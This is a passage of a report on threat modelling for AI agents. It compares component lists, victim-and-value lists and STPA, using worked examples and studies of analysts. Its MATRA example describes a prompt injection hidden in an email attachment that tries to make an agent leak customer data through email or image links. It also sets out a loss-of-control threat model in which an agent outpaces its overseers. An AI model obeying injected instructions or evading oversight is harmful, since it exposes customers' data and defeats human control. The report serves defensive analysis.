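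The user of ThreatFinderAI first names a key asset and a security property, such as customer data and its confidentiality. The user then draws the system with 72 ready-made symbols, taken from a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Each symbol has a label such as data, model, procedure, actor or infrastructure. The tool uses the labels to look up threats to those assets in ATLAS or in a catalogue from either ENISA or OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The user decides which threats apply.

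In the trial, four experts first modelled a healthcare platform by hand and found 44 threats. Two of them knew conventional security, one knew AI security and one was a data scientist. Seven people without security training then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats. Three of those four had degrees in data science or software, and the fourth was a pharmacist who had struggled to identify the assets.

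The result is encouraging, but the participants had an easier task than the experts. ThreatFinderAI's library contained 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found, so the participants only had to recognise relevant threats, not come up with them. Someone who accepted all 96 would also have identified every relevant one. Von der Assen and colleagues say that users still had to discard less relevant threats, but don't report how many they wrongly kept. The study also didn't test how people without security training would do without the tool.

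The participants also rated the tool on a standard usability questionnaire. Their scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged about 62, which the paper calls acceptable.

In a separate case study, a legal advice company considered using a language model to draft objection letters for its customers. ThreatFinderAI identified ten assets in a diagram drawn by an architect who had never used the OWASP catalogue, and choosing confidentiality as the goal narrowed them to four. The two main threats were that customers' information could leak through the prompt and that sensitive or copyrighted text could appear in the letters. The suggested controls were useful and included removing names before the prompt reached the model and having a person check each letter.

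### The seven layers of MAESTRO

MAESTRO, a framework for agents, divides the system into layers rather than types of asset. Huang (2025) published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He argues that STRIDE and other general methods lack categories for problems such as poisoned training data or agents that collude.

| Layer | What it contains | One of Huang's threats |
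|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core model | Someone copies the model by sending it queries |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and retrieval systems | Someone corrupts the training data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines that run the agent | Someone uses the machines to mine cryptocurrency |
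| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs expose sensitive information |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to all the other layers | An attacker evades an AI security tool |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and marketplaces for agents | Fake reviews promote a malicious agent |

The analyst assigns the parts of the system to layers, then works through the threats listed for each. The analyst also looks for attacks that cross layers. For example, an intruder might break into the machines in layer 4, corrupt the data in layer 2 and so spoil the next version of the model in layer 1. Intel's dependency rule describes the same kind of spread, but it also lets the analyst estimate how much control the intruder keeps as the attack spreads.

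Huang illustrates the framework with brief scenarios and doesn't test it on a complete system. Others have since applied it. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) matches the parts of a web-browsing agent to the layers, and *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) uses them for an agent that monitors a network. These applications don't show that the layers help analysts find more threats than another list would.

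A longer playbook, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, turns the framework into ten phases. In phase 2, the team inventories all the components. In phase 5, it lists the critical assets, such as personal data, system prompts, model weights and the agent's memory, and traces where each is created, stored, sent and deleted. Keeping the two lists separate avoids calling every box on the diagram an asset, a mistake Shostack complained about.

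### Harm outside the system

Intel's eight asset types cover only the system that builds and runs the AI, leaving out people and everything else outside it. If the holiday agent overloads the Catalan government's website, the closest asset type is "outputs", which includes requests to use a tool. An analyst could record that an attacker had influenced the agent's output and complete the analysis without mentioning the website.

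The same thing happens with the backdoor attack in Intel's own example. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain in the text that the forbidden ads could reach millions of internet users. But in the impact row of their summary table, they write only that the attacker can influence how the filter classifies certain images, and they leave out the people who would see racist or extremist ads.

The Intel method supplements a team's existing threat model, which could list other assets. Its coding agent example also adds assets to suit the system. But none of the eight asset types would lead an analyst to consider people outside the company.

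The other component lists include more people but cover little of what those people could lose. ThreatFinderAI has symbols for actors, but in the legal case it counted the leak of customers' information as a cost to the company. The estimates allowed for up to two fines in ten years, at 10,000 to 100,000 Swiss francs each, and up to five losses of customers, at 100,000 to 500,000 francs each. They had no entry for the harm to the people whose legal problems became public. The MAESTRO playbook puts human users and third-party services in layer 7, so the government's website would at least appear in the inventory. However, the playbook tells teams to identify only business owners, data owners, compliance officers and technical leads as stakeholders.

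Defenders of component lists can reply that a team can finish a list of parts and act on it. The parts are countable, and ThreatFinderAI can read them off a diagram, but nobody can be sure of having listed everyone an agent might hurt. A part also usually has a team that looks after it and can change it, and it is much easier to make a team responsible for protecting a database than for protecting "the public". The MAESTRO playbook requires at least one control to prevent each serious threat and one to detect it, and its repair plan names the team responsible.

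*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) illustrates the link between parts and controls with a model of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, working for a developer who runs a booking website. The agent answers customers' emails and can look up their records. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment, hoping to obtain other customers' data.

For the attack to succeed, the customer has to manipulate the model and get the data out. MATRA rates the likelihood of each step by its easiest route. Because the attack needs both steps, MATRA uses the lower rating as the likelihood of the whole attack, then multiplies it by the impact to get the risk. With the agent's default settings, both likelihoods and the impact are high (3), so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9.

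Running the agent's commands in a *sandbox* without network access blocks one way of sending the data out, but the risk stays at 9 because the agent can still email the data or hide it in an image link that the developer's messaging app opens automatically. If the developer also limits whom the agent can email and strips encoded data from its links, the data is unlikely to get out and the risk falls to 1 × 3 = 3, although the customer can still manipulate the model as easily as before. The scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements from real attacks, but the analysis shows which parts to change and why the sandbox alone isn't enough.

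Listing components as assets is less helpful for considering harm to customers. MATRA takes its assets from a diagram of the system, and stakeholders assess the "business impact" of each one being compromised. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of the customer data leak as high because of its regulatory implications. The customers are protected because the developer could get into trouble for exposing their data. Someone with no data in the system and no regulator to take up their case might not appear in the analysis.

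## Listing victims, values and losses

MATRA starts from a diagram of the system, but analysts can also start from people, such as the booking website's customers, and work out what those people could lose before studying the parts of the system. They can do this with a deck of cards from 2013, a list that Microsoft published in 2026, or a procedure that safety engineers use to prevent plane crashes and other accidents.

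### Cards about human impact

*The Security Cards* (Denning, Friedman and Kohno, 2013) is a deck of 42 cards meant to help people think more broadly about security threats. Two University of Washington laboratories made it, one that works on security and privacy and one that works on value-sensitive design, which means designing technology around what matters to the people it affects. Each card has a title and photograph on one side and an explanation with examples on the other.

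Three of the four suits cover the attacker's motivations, resources and methods. The fourth suit, Human Impact, goes with the question "If your system is compromised, what human assets could be impacted?" Its cards are The Biosphere, Emotional Wellbeing, Financial Wellbeing, Personal Data, Physical Wellbeing, Relationships, Societal Wellbeing and Unusual Impacts. Denning and colleagues included this suit to broaden people's analyses.

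Only one of these cards, Personal Data, resembles an entry on a typical component list. Suppose the holiday agent copies a colleague's leave record into a public web form. An analyst with a component list would record this once, as a failure of confidentiality. A group using the cards might notice that the colleague's manager could learn she took a day off for a job interview (Relationships), or that a violent former partner could learn when she will be at home (Physical Wellbeing). The same leak could harm some people much more than others.

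The University of Washington's website *The Security Cards* suggests an exercise in which groups of three to five people rank the cards in each suit by how relevant they are to the system and how much risk they present. Each group then discusses its reasons and looks for particular attacks or attackers that have emerged. The website also has templates for making new cards.

The cards don't link impacts to parts of the system, so a group that ranks Relationships first still has to work out which database or tool could do the damage. The cards are also about attacks, so a group using them may not think of an agent that harms someone by mistake. Researchers have since tested the cards in an experiment with analysts.

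### Microsoft's five assets

Although it had once dropped asset enumeration from its method for ordinary software, Microsoft now advises teams building AI systems to "start with assets, not attacks". It gives five common examples:

- the safety of users, especially when they may act on the system's guidance
- users' trust in what the system produces and does
- the privacy and security of sensitive data about users and the business
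- the integrity of instructions, prompts and other context
- the integrity of an agent's actions and their downstream effects.

This list combines the two approaches by including both components (instructions and prompts) and things a person can lose (safety and trust). The first three entries mention users, but none mentions anyone outside the system, so someone who never uses it would have to come under "downstream effects". The Catalan government's website fits there, but the analyst would have to think of it without help from the list.

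A threat model that lists user safety as an asset also covers accidents. Microsoft warns that people may overestimate an AI system, use its answers for purposes its designers never intended, or accept wrong answers because the errors are hard to spot. In each case, someone can get hurt without an attacker stealing or corrupting anything.

Microsoft says that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures of these assets cause the most lasting damage. It gives no figures for either claim. The first is plausible, because organizations usually make a team responsible for a database but not for trust.

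The guidance also departs from the usual practice, which MATRA follows, of multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this fails for very large systems, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It wants teams to prioritize by impact and use likelihood to choose the response. A rare but severe failure might call for human review, while frequent failures need automatic controls.

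The argument depends heavily on scale. If an agent handles 50 invoices a week, a one-in-a-million error should occur about once in 385 years. Even for a large system, part of the problem is that the team measured likelihood per interaction. If it had estimated failures per day, it would not have called the error unlikely.

### Losses and hazards in safety engineering

Safety engineers have a more detailed procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson of MIT, one of STPA's developers, writes that most of her field's tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents. Older methods mostly trace an accident back to something that broke. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

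The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the procedure into four steps. In the first, the analysts identify the stakeholders, find out what they value and turn each value into a *loss*, an outcome that stakeholders consider unacceptable. For example, if stakeholders value human life, the loss is "loss of life or injury to people". Other examples include environmental damage, leaks of sensitive information and damage to objects outside a vehicle. A loss can involve things that the designers don't control. It should not mention a component or a cause, so "brake failure" doesn't qualify.

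The analysts then look for *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment. Engineers at a nuclear power plant treat a release of radioactive material as the hazard because they can control whether it happens, whereas they can't control the wind or, sometimes, where the nearest city is. For an aircraft, one hazard is coming too close to other objects on the ground. The analysts list the losses that each hazard could cause. They also reverse each hazard to get a rule that the system must obey, such as keeping a minimum distance, and decide what should happen if the system breaks that rule.

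The analysts first consider the parts of the system in the second step, when they draw a *control structure*. This diagram shows who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. On an aircraft, for example, the flight crew can give commands to a brake control unit, which operates the wheel brakes and receives information about the wheels' speed. Both people and software appear as controllers. Every controller relies on a *process model*, a representation of the thing it controls, and this model can be wrong.

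In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which each command could create a hazard. For a command to brake, they would be:

- The controller doesn't give the command, so the aircraft fails to slow down after landing.
- The controller gives the command when it shouldn't, for example during a normal takeoff.
- The controller gives the command too early or too late.
- The controller stops braking too soon or keeps braking for too long.

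The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, the handbook's term for explanations of how each of these could happen. For example, the brake unit might rely on switches that detect weight on the wheels to determine whether the aircraft has landed. If the switches miss the landing, the unit won't brake, even though neither it nor the brakes are faulty. Analysts also consider cases where a controller gives the right command but the aircraft doesn't respond as expected.

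Leveson and Thomas recommend starting the analysis before the designers have settled the details. At that stage the system may have no components to list, but analysts can already list losses such as the death of passengers. The losses also stay much the same when the design changes. If an aircraft maker switches to a different kind of brake, it will have to revise the later steps of the analysis, but passenger deaths will remain on the list of losses.

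Analysts using STPA first agree on what the components must not be allowed to cause. They later cover the components in as much detail as a component list does, and often in more.

### What three AI projects could cost people

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. One warns doctors in the Netherlands that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. Another, under development in Canada, adjusts the insulin that an artificial pancreas gives a person with diabetes. The third is a type of system, an image generator that artists use to make video storyboards. The paper identifies 14 losses and divides them into three categories.

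| System | Safety-critical losses | Performance-related losses | Sociotechnical losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Babies' lives or health | Time; the physician's reputation | Patients' privacy |
| Insulin dosing | The patient's life or health | Efficiency; money | Quality of life, including comfort and autonomy |
| Storyboarding | None | Efficiency; quality; reputation | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

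*Sociotechnical* losses are harms to individuals or groups that fall outside the other two categories. Only two of the 14 losses involve death or injury, the traditional concerns of safety engineering. An analysis limited to those two losses would have found nothing wrong with the image generator.

The losses in the table also depend heavily on whom the analysts ask. For storyboarding, the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people, including artists who use the tools. The resulting list mostly covers losses that such artists would worry about, and omits the lost income of an illustrator whose client now uses the generator instead. For the medical systems, the lead author met mainly with developers and researchers. Some entries don't name a victim. "Loss of money" could refer to the patient, the insurer or the manufacturer, and each would need different protection.

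Rismani and colleagues suggest drawing on published lists of harms, industry regulations and research with affected communities to identify losses. This is sensible because even a careful analyst won't think of everyone who could be harmed, but it makes the first step much slower than reading components off a diagram.

The later steps produced findings that the analysts would probably have missed if they had only listed weights, databases and interfaces. If a hospital requires its physicians to follow the sepsis warnings, the AI system in effect controls the physicians, although on paper it only advises them. A physician who doesn't understand the reason for a warning might then order the wrong test. The analysts found this by considering who has authority over whom.

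### Losses at an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA to study what could happen when an AI company lets an agent write the company's internal code. They based their imaginary company on public documents from real ones. They define *loss of control* as people no longer being able to limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm.

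One analysis starts with six losses a company could suffer: loss of intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its systems and code. It derives eight hazards from these. One is that an AI agent works too fast for the people and software overseeing it to notice a problem and intervene.

The control structure has a safety team and a software engineer above the agent, and the company's code below it. One of the safety team's possible unsafe actions is to shut the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because approval is slow or because an alert is waiting in a queue. The company could therefore lose control even if the monitor, the reviewers and the off switch all worked properly, and an analyst who checked each of them separately might miss the problem.

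STPA produced a long list here too. The researchers examined only seven commands but, with a language model's help, came up with about 250 loss scenarios. These were too detailed to be useful, so the researchers used another model to group them into fewer types.

Carlucci and colleagues defined the stakeholders as AI developers and their executives, and none of the six losses they list is an injury to a member of the public. They acknowledge that this seems to understate the stakes, since society could suffer much worse than a drop in revenue. They kept the company's perspective because they thought that mixing the company's losses with society's would make the analysis too vague to act on. An analysis that begins with losses includes victims outside the company only if someone decides that they are stakeholders. Theirs did not include them, so it has much the same gap as the component lists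 of Tidjon and Khomh, for whom an asset had to belong to the organisation.

Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control belongs on a list of losses. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe losses as real-world outcomes, such as economic collapse or human extinction, and hazards as states inside the system. They report that the more common view treats losing control as a hazardous state that may lead to harm. Others consider it a psychological harm in its own right. Sean Fillingham worked on both papers, and the second lists loss of human control as one of its six losses.

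Shostack's third meaning of "asset" raises the same question. If control is valuable only because losing it leads to other harms, it is something like a stepping stone. If people also value control for itself, a company that loses it has harmed them even when nothing else goes wrong. An analyst who treats losing control as a hazard has to show what harm could follow, while one who treats it as a loss in itself does not.

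### An agent that pays invoices

The next example was invented for this report. A workshop with twelve employees makes furniture to order. Its agent reads the firm's email, checks each invoice against the workshop's orders and pays it from the workshop's bank account. It also writes to suppliers and customers when something doesn't match.

A component list for the agent might look like this.

| Component | What could happen to it |
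|---|---|
| Language model, rented from another company | A malicious email makes it act for the attacker |
| Standing instructions | An attacker reads them to learn the payment limits |
| Mailbox | A fraudster reads it or sends forged invoices to it |
| Supplier list, with bank details | A fraudster replaces a supplier's account number |
| Payment tool and bank login | A thief steals the login and empties the account |
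| Email tool | A fraudster uses it to send fake payment requests |
| Memory of earlier invoices | An attacker plants a false note for the agent to use later |
| Payment log | A thief deletes the evidence |

A victim-and-value list for the same agent identifies who could be harmed and what they value. The workshop owns the agent and, under the definition in *Owner-Harm* (2026), is also accountable for what the agent does.

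| Victim | What they could lose |
|---|---|
| The workshop | Money; accurate accounts; suppliers' willingness to deliver before payment |
| Employees | Wages on time, if the account runs out of money; the privacy of payslips and sick notes in the mailbox |
| Suppliers | Payment on time; the secrecy of their prices and bank details |
| Customers | Furniture on the promised date; the privacy of their addresses |
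| Strangers the agent emails | Time and peace of mind, if the agent demands money they don't owe; their savings, if a fraudster uses the agent to trick them |

The workshop buys from two unrelated companies, Northgate Timber and Northgate Tiles. In March, Northgate Timber sends an invoice for £4,800. The agent confuses the two names and pays Northgate Tiles. It then emails Northgate Timber to say that the money is on its way, and saves a note linking the invoice to the tile company.

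An analyst with the component list would look for an attack on one of the components and find none. The bank login is still secret, the supplier list is accurate and the agent had permission to pay both companies. An analyst who also considers mistakes could reasonably think of a payment to the wrong account when examining the payment tool, and would probably record it as a £4,800 loss to the workshop.

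The workshop may get its money back, since Northgate Tiles is honest. The other losses are easier to overlook. Northgate Timber has received an incorrect email notice of payment but no money. If it stops delivering wood, a customer's table will be late. Northgate Tiles has to spend time returning a payment it never asked for. None of these losses would appear on the component list, because the two companies and the customer are not part of the agent.

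The victim-and-value list brings up most of these harms quickly. It includes suppliers' payments and customers' delivery dates, although the tile company's wasted time is easy to miss there too. But the list doesn't show what to fix. "Payment on time" doesn't direct the analyst to how the agent matches names, or to its memory, where the mistaken note could cause April's payment to go to the same wrong place. The analyst might also forget the payment log, because nobody on the list would immediately lose anything if it disappeared. Without the log, though, the bookkeeper would struggle to find out where the money went.

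With STPA, the analyst would go through both kinds of information in order. One loss is that a supplier doesn't receive money it is owed. The corresponding hazard is that the workshop pays an account that doesn't belong to the company that sent the invoice. In the control structure, the bookkeeper directs the agent, the agent gives commands to the payment tool, and the bank sends back a confirmation. The command to pay can go wrong in four ways:

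| Type of unsafe action | In the workshop |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't pay | It mistakes a genuine invoice for a duplicate |
| The agent pays when it shouldn't | It pays Northgate Tiles for Northgate Timber's wood |
| The agent pays at the wrong time | It pays a new account before the bookkeeper has checked it |
| The agent keeps paying for too long | It continues a monthly payment after the contract ends |

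Suppose the bank's confirmation shows the amount but not the account holder's name. The agent is wrong about the payment, and nothing in the feedback corrects it. The bookkeeper sees a payment of £4,800 against an invoice for £4,800 and assumes everything is fine.

This scenario suggests two fixes. Software outside the language model could compare the account number on the invoice with the one the agent is about to pay, and block the payment unless the numbers match and the account is already on the supplier list. The confirmation sent to the bookkeeper could also name the recipient of the money. The first fix would also stop many forged invoices, but not a fraudster who had already changed the supplier list. The analyst is more likely to think of that threat when working from the component list.

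### Deciding when the list is long enough

One objection to listing victims and values is that the lists have no natural end. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) includes dead people whose reputations someone could damage, marginalised groups, rivers and oceans, and infrastructure such as roads and satellites. The workshop's failure to pay the timber company might also harm the company's employees, their landlords, and so on. A small firm can't consider everyone who might suffer from a late payment.

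A component list is finite, but the analysis that follows can still be very long, as with STRIDE. Analysts using either method have to decide what to leave out.

In their safety engineering handbook, Leveson and Thomas let analysts rank losses and tell them to write down any they exclude. If there are more than seven to ten hazards, they recommend combining some and adding detail later. Designers or operators must be able to control or manage each hazard, so weather is not listed even when it affects the outcome.

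Because hazards are linked to losses, the analyst can stop adding victims when new ones no longer lead to new hazards. The timber company's employees could lose wages if the workshop doesn't pay, but this comes from the same hazard as the company's loss, and the same check on account numbers protects both. Strangers who get emails from the agent should have their own entry because they add the hazard that the agent demands money from people who don't owe any.

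These rules work best for an agent with a narrow job. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) limits its method to such agents because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for one that might do anything. The workshop can list most of the people its payments affect, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant can't do this nearly as well, so the objection is much stronger for that kind of assistant.

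A stopping rule can also be unfair. The people who decide which losses are important are usually building or buying the system, and they may find it easy to exclude someone who has no part in the decision. If they record the exclusions in writing, outsiders can at least see who was left out and complain. Carlucci and colleagues explained their exclusion of society, which made it easy to criticise.

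Different analysts will still produce different lists. Christl and Tarrach objected to asset lists for this reason. Carlucci and colleagues accept that the objection also applies to STPA, but argue that the method makes the analyst's judgements visible without removing the need for them. This is a fair defence of using such a list in a discussion, but a weaker one if a regulator wants to compare two companies.

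### When people want different things

Suppose the workshop delays every payment to a new bank account until the bookkeeper has phoned the supplier. This protects the workshop from fraud, but it also makes an honest supplier who has just changed banks wait for the money. Listing what both parties value doesn't settle whose interests should take priority.

The conflict exists even if nobody writes it down. A component list contains similar conflicts. For example, locking the payment tool protects its integrity but makes it less available. The handbook gives the example of air traffic control, which has to get many aircraft through the same airspace while keeping them apart, so some aircraft may not get the best route.

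Doshi and colleagues analyze a conflict of this kind that involves no attacker. In their example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then emails the user's colleagues and reveals the reason.

Doshi and colleagues first identify the user as a direct stakeholder and the other attendees as indirect ones. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value hearing about changes in good time. They may turn up for a meeting that isn't happening if the agent tells them nothing, but they learn about the treatment if it tells them everything. The researchers then turn each value into a loss, look for behaviour that could cause it and decide which losses are important enough to prevent.

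The two resulting requirements are that the agent must notify everyone promptly when it changes an event, and that the emails must not include private information unless the user has authorised it. These are compatible because colleagues need to know the new time but not the reason. Some apparent conflicts disappear once the analyst works out exactly what each person wants.

The researchers then convert the requirements into rules that software can check whenever the agent tries to use a tool. They sort the rules into four kinds:

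- A *blocklist* forbids some actions, such as putting private data in an email.
- A *mustlist* requires others, such as one email to each attendee after a change.
- An *allowlist* lets low-risk actions go ahead without asking the user.
- A *confirmation* rule refers uncertain or serious cases to the user.

A developer can still set the rules badly. Doshi et al. mention a cautious option that stops the agent from sending any email after it has read the calendar. This would protect the user's privacy, but the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so it might never be able to tell the colleagues about the new time. The method makes this trade-off explicit but does not resolve it.

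Microsoft recommends setting "never do" boundaries early, on the grounds that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. The workshop could decide that, however urgent a request sounds, its agent must never email a payslip outside the firm or change a supplier's bank details in response to an email.

A boundary covers only the cases its writers foresaw. If the workshop's rule had been "never pay an account that isn't on the supplier list", the payment to Northgate Tiles, which is on the list, would have gone through. A model also may not follow a rule in its prompt, so Doshi and colleagues want separate software to enforce the rules.

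### Making trust checkable

Trust is the hardest of Microsoft's assets to use in an analysis because engineers can't test it the way they can test whether a database rejects a wrong password. Microsoft's companion page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, calls trust and correct responses "non-traditional assets". It suggests ways for teams to measure their progress that are useful but don't measure trust, such as checking whether they can trace the system's prompts and tool use, and whether they detect misuse themselves or mainly hear about it from users.

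Trust also isn't always worth protecting. Microsoft itself warns about users who rely on AI too much. The workshop's suppliers need the agent's messages to be true. If the agent concealed its mistakes, they might trust it for longer and be worse off.

Leveson and Thomas deal with a similar problem by telling analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't tell the analyst what to look for, whereas an aircraft being too close to another one is a specific condition. The workshop can likewise replace "loss of suppliers' trust" with "the agent tells a supplier that it has paid before the bank has confirmed the payment", which software can check by comparing the agent's emails with the bank's records.

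The translation loses some of the original meaning. A supplier might stop trusting the workshop because a machine now answers its emails, even if every answer is correct. No check on the email tool would reveal this, so the workshop would have to ask its suppliers.

The workshop can do the same for its other values, linking each one to the components that could damage it and to something the workshop can check.

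| What someone values | Components that could damage it | What the workshop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' payment on time | Supplier list, memory, payment tool | The account number on the invoice matches the account that the agent is about to pay |
| Truthful messages to suppliers | Email tool, payment log | The bank has confirmed a payment before the agent announces it |
| Privacy of employees' payslips | Mailbox, email tool | No email containing a payslip leaves the firm |
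| Customers' delivery dates | Supplier list, payment tool | The bookkeeper gets a warning when a payment for materials is late |
| Strangers' freedom from false demands | Email tool, memory | The bookkeeper approves any demand for money to a new address |

The best argument for listing components is that a team can take responsibility for a component more easily than for "the public". A threat model can keep this advantage by recording who depends on each component and which checks protect them. Whoever looks after a workshop's email tool can then see that suppliers, employees and strangers all depend on it. If the workshop later replaces the tool, it will know which checks to repeat and whom they protect.

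The links take time to make, and the evidence that they work on real agents is still limited. Doshi and colleagues tested theirs on a mathematical model of the calendar agent, using a program called Alloy that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found a way for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants under the rules. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent. The protection also depends on accurate labels. If the calendar tool marks the medical appointment as public, the agent can email it to the user's colleagues without breaking the rules.

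## Controlled studies of security analysts

If the starting point of a threat model matters, analysts who start from different places should find different threats in the same system. Several research groups have tested this by teaching people a method, giving them a system and counting the threats they reported. These studies are the best evidence on how much a method changes what people find, but none of those below compared a component list with a victim-and-value list, and most of the systems had no AI in them.

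### Three methods at the Software Engineering Institute

The largest study, run in 2015 and 2016 at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, compared STRIDE, the Security Cards and Persona non Grata. STRIDE starts from a diagram of the system, the Security Cards start from discussion topics that include human impact, and Persona non Grata starts from an invented attacker. In Persona non Grata, analysts write down the attacker's motives, goals and skills, then work out the steps the attacker could take, which they call *misuse cases*.

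Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, gives the example of Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority. When the authority turns him down for a job, he decides to take revenge on it and his former employer. He wants to leak raw sewage into parks and rivers, make the leaks look like malfunctions and turn the public against both organisations. His misuse cases include stealing a control computer and a radio, imitating a pumping station, disabling the alarms and ordering the real stations to release sewage. Mead based Mike on Vitek Boden, who was convicted of causing a sewage release in Queensland in 2000.

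Mike's story includes people who use the parks and rivers, because his plan depends on making them angry. But a persona is much less helpful for harm that nobody intends, such as the furniture workshop's payment to the wrong Northgate company.

More than 250 people took part in the study, including novices, practitioners who had returned to studying, and working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another method and applied it to a second system. The systems were an aircraft maintenance app and a group of drones. The main measure was how many of the threat types professionals had identified also appeared in the teams' reports.

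| Method | Teams compared | Types of threat found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Varied greatly from team to team | Few |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all types, but with substantial variation between teams | Many |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A narrower set, with the least variation between teams | Few |

*Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a later survey from the institute, repeats the findings on the cards and personas and suggests using the cards for non-standard situations.

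The phrase "almost all types" describes the card teams as a group. Mead also reports that no method led teams to report most of the valid threats, so a company with one team and one deck of cards should expect to miss many of them.

The number of teams also affects the comparison. Suppose any team has a 10% chance of reporting some unusual threat, whatever method it uses. The chance that at least one of 23 teams reports it is 1 − 0.9²³, or about 91%. With 13 teams it is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. The cards would seem to cover more threats than STRIDE even if the two methods were equally good. It's unclear how much of the observed difference this explains.

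The false positives are also hard to interpret. Teams using some methods listed many types of threat that the professionals hadn't, and Mead acknowledges that these may have been "just unusual" rather than wrong. If the professionals thought mainly about attacks on components, a team's concern about a drone falling on a farmer could have been counted as a false positive. The measure may therefore penalize a method that encourages people to think about bystanders.

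The study was also somewhat unfair to STRIDE because it concentrated on the early stages of development, and STRIDE works best a little later, when a team can draw the system's data flows. The researchers thought that the threats STRIDE teams reported depended more on the members' backgrounds than on the method. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had already tested STRIDE on 57 final-year master's students (*A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*). Shevchenko and colleagues summarise the results of that test as a moderately low rate of false positives and a moderately high rate of missed threats, which fits what the institute found.

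In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) planned a study to separate the effect of the analyst from the effect of the method. They would give students the same diagram and technique, then see whether the results varied with gender, education or nationality.

Even if the cards do lead people to more types of threat, the reason may be something other than thinking about victims, since the deck is mostly about the attacker and replaces a checklist with open discussion. To find out what the Human Impact suit contributes, researchers would have to give some teams the full deck and others the deck without that suit.

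### Combining the cards and the personas

The institute's researchers believed that combining the cards with Persona non Grata would make the results more complete and more consistent. In the hybrid method they published in 2018, a team first agrees on the system's business goal, assets and security goals. The team then brainstorms with the cards and invents attackers, keeping every idea, however unlikely. It later drops any attacker who has no realistic way in and uses what remains in a formal risk assessment.

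One of the brainstorming questions is "what assets, both human and system, could be impacted?" Answering this requires listing both the system's components and the possible victims and things of value. The method also requires participants from at least three groups: people who use or buy the system, engineers who build it, and security experts. Mead notes that a research organisation's scientists, directors and personnel staff would each have their own ideas about what needs protecting.

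The method allows teams to include other relevant stakeholders but doesn't require it, so people outside the system take part only if someone invites them. If a team thinks of a harm to a stranger but can't think of anyone with a reason to cause it, the team may drop the harm along with the attacker. By the time of the 2018 survey, the researchers had applied the method to only one scenario, so their belief that it would outperform its parts remained largely untested.

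### Ranking assets before looking for threats

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues come closer to testing the asset step itself in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, which compares ordinary STRIDE with eSTRIDE at two vehicle companies. STRIDE is a *risk-last* method, in which a team finds threats and then ranks them. In a *risk-first* method such as eSTRIDE, the team ranks its assets first and uses the ranking to decide where to look for threats.

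Teams at a company that makes trucks, buses and construction equipment and has more than 100,000 employees studied a system that lets a driver update the software in a truck's control unit through a phone app. The paper uses a simplified version of this system to explain eSTRIDE. The asset is the new software, whose integrity is a high priority and whose confidentiality and availability are low priorities. The analysts mark where the software starts and ends up, then follow it from the online store through the phone and a wireless adapter to the truck, without examining every element on the diagram.

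The priorities also shorten the STRIDE table. When only integrity is rated high, the analysts can skip information disclosure and denial of service but keep tampering. They also keep spoofing and elevation of privilege, because an attacker who pretends to be someone else or gains extra permissions could threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. They can cut more threats if they write down an assumption about an existing defence, such as an encrypted connection.

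Fifteen people took part. At the truck company, three used STRIDE and four used eSTRIDE, and most had security training. The other company develops and tests self-driving technology, and two teams studied its rig for testing vehicle components. Each team had three people with little security background and a student observer. The last row of the table below shows the number of high-priority threats divided by the total time, a calculation that isn't in the paper.

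| | Truck company, STRIDE | Truck company, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| High-priority threats per hour | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

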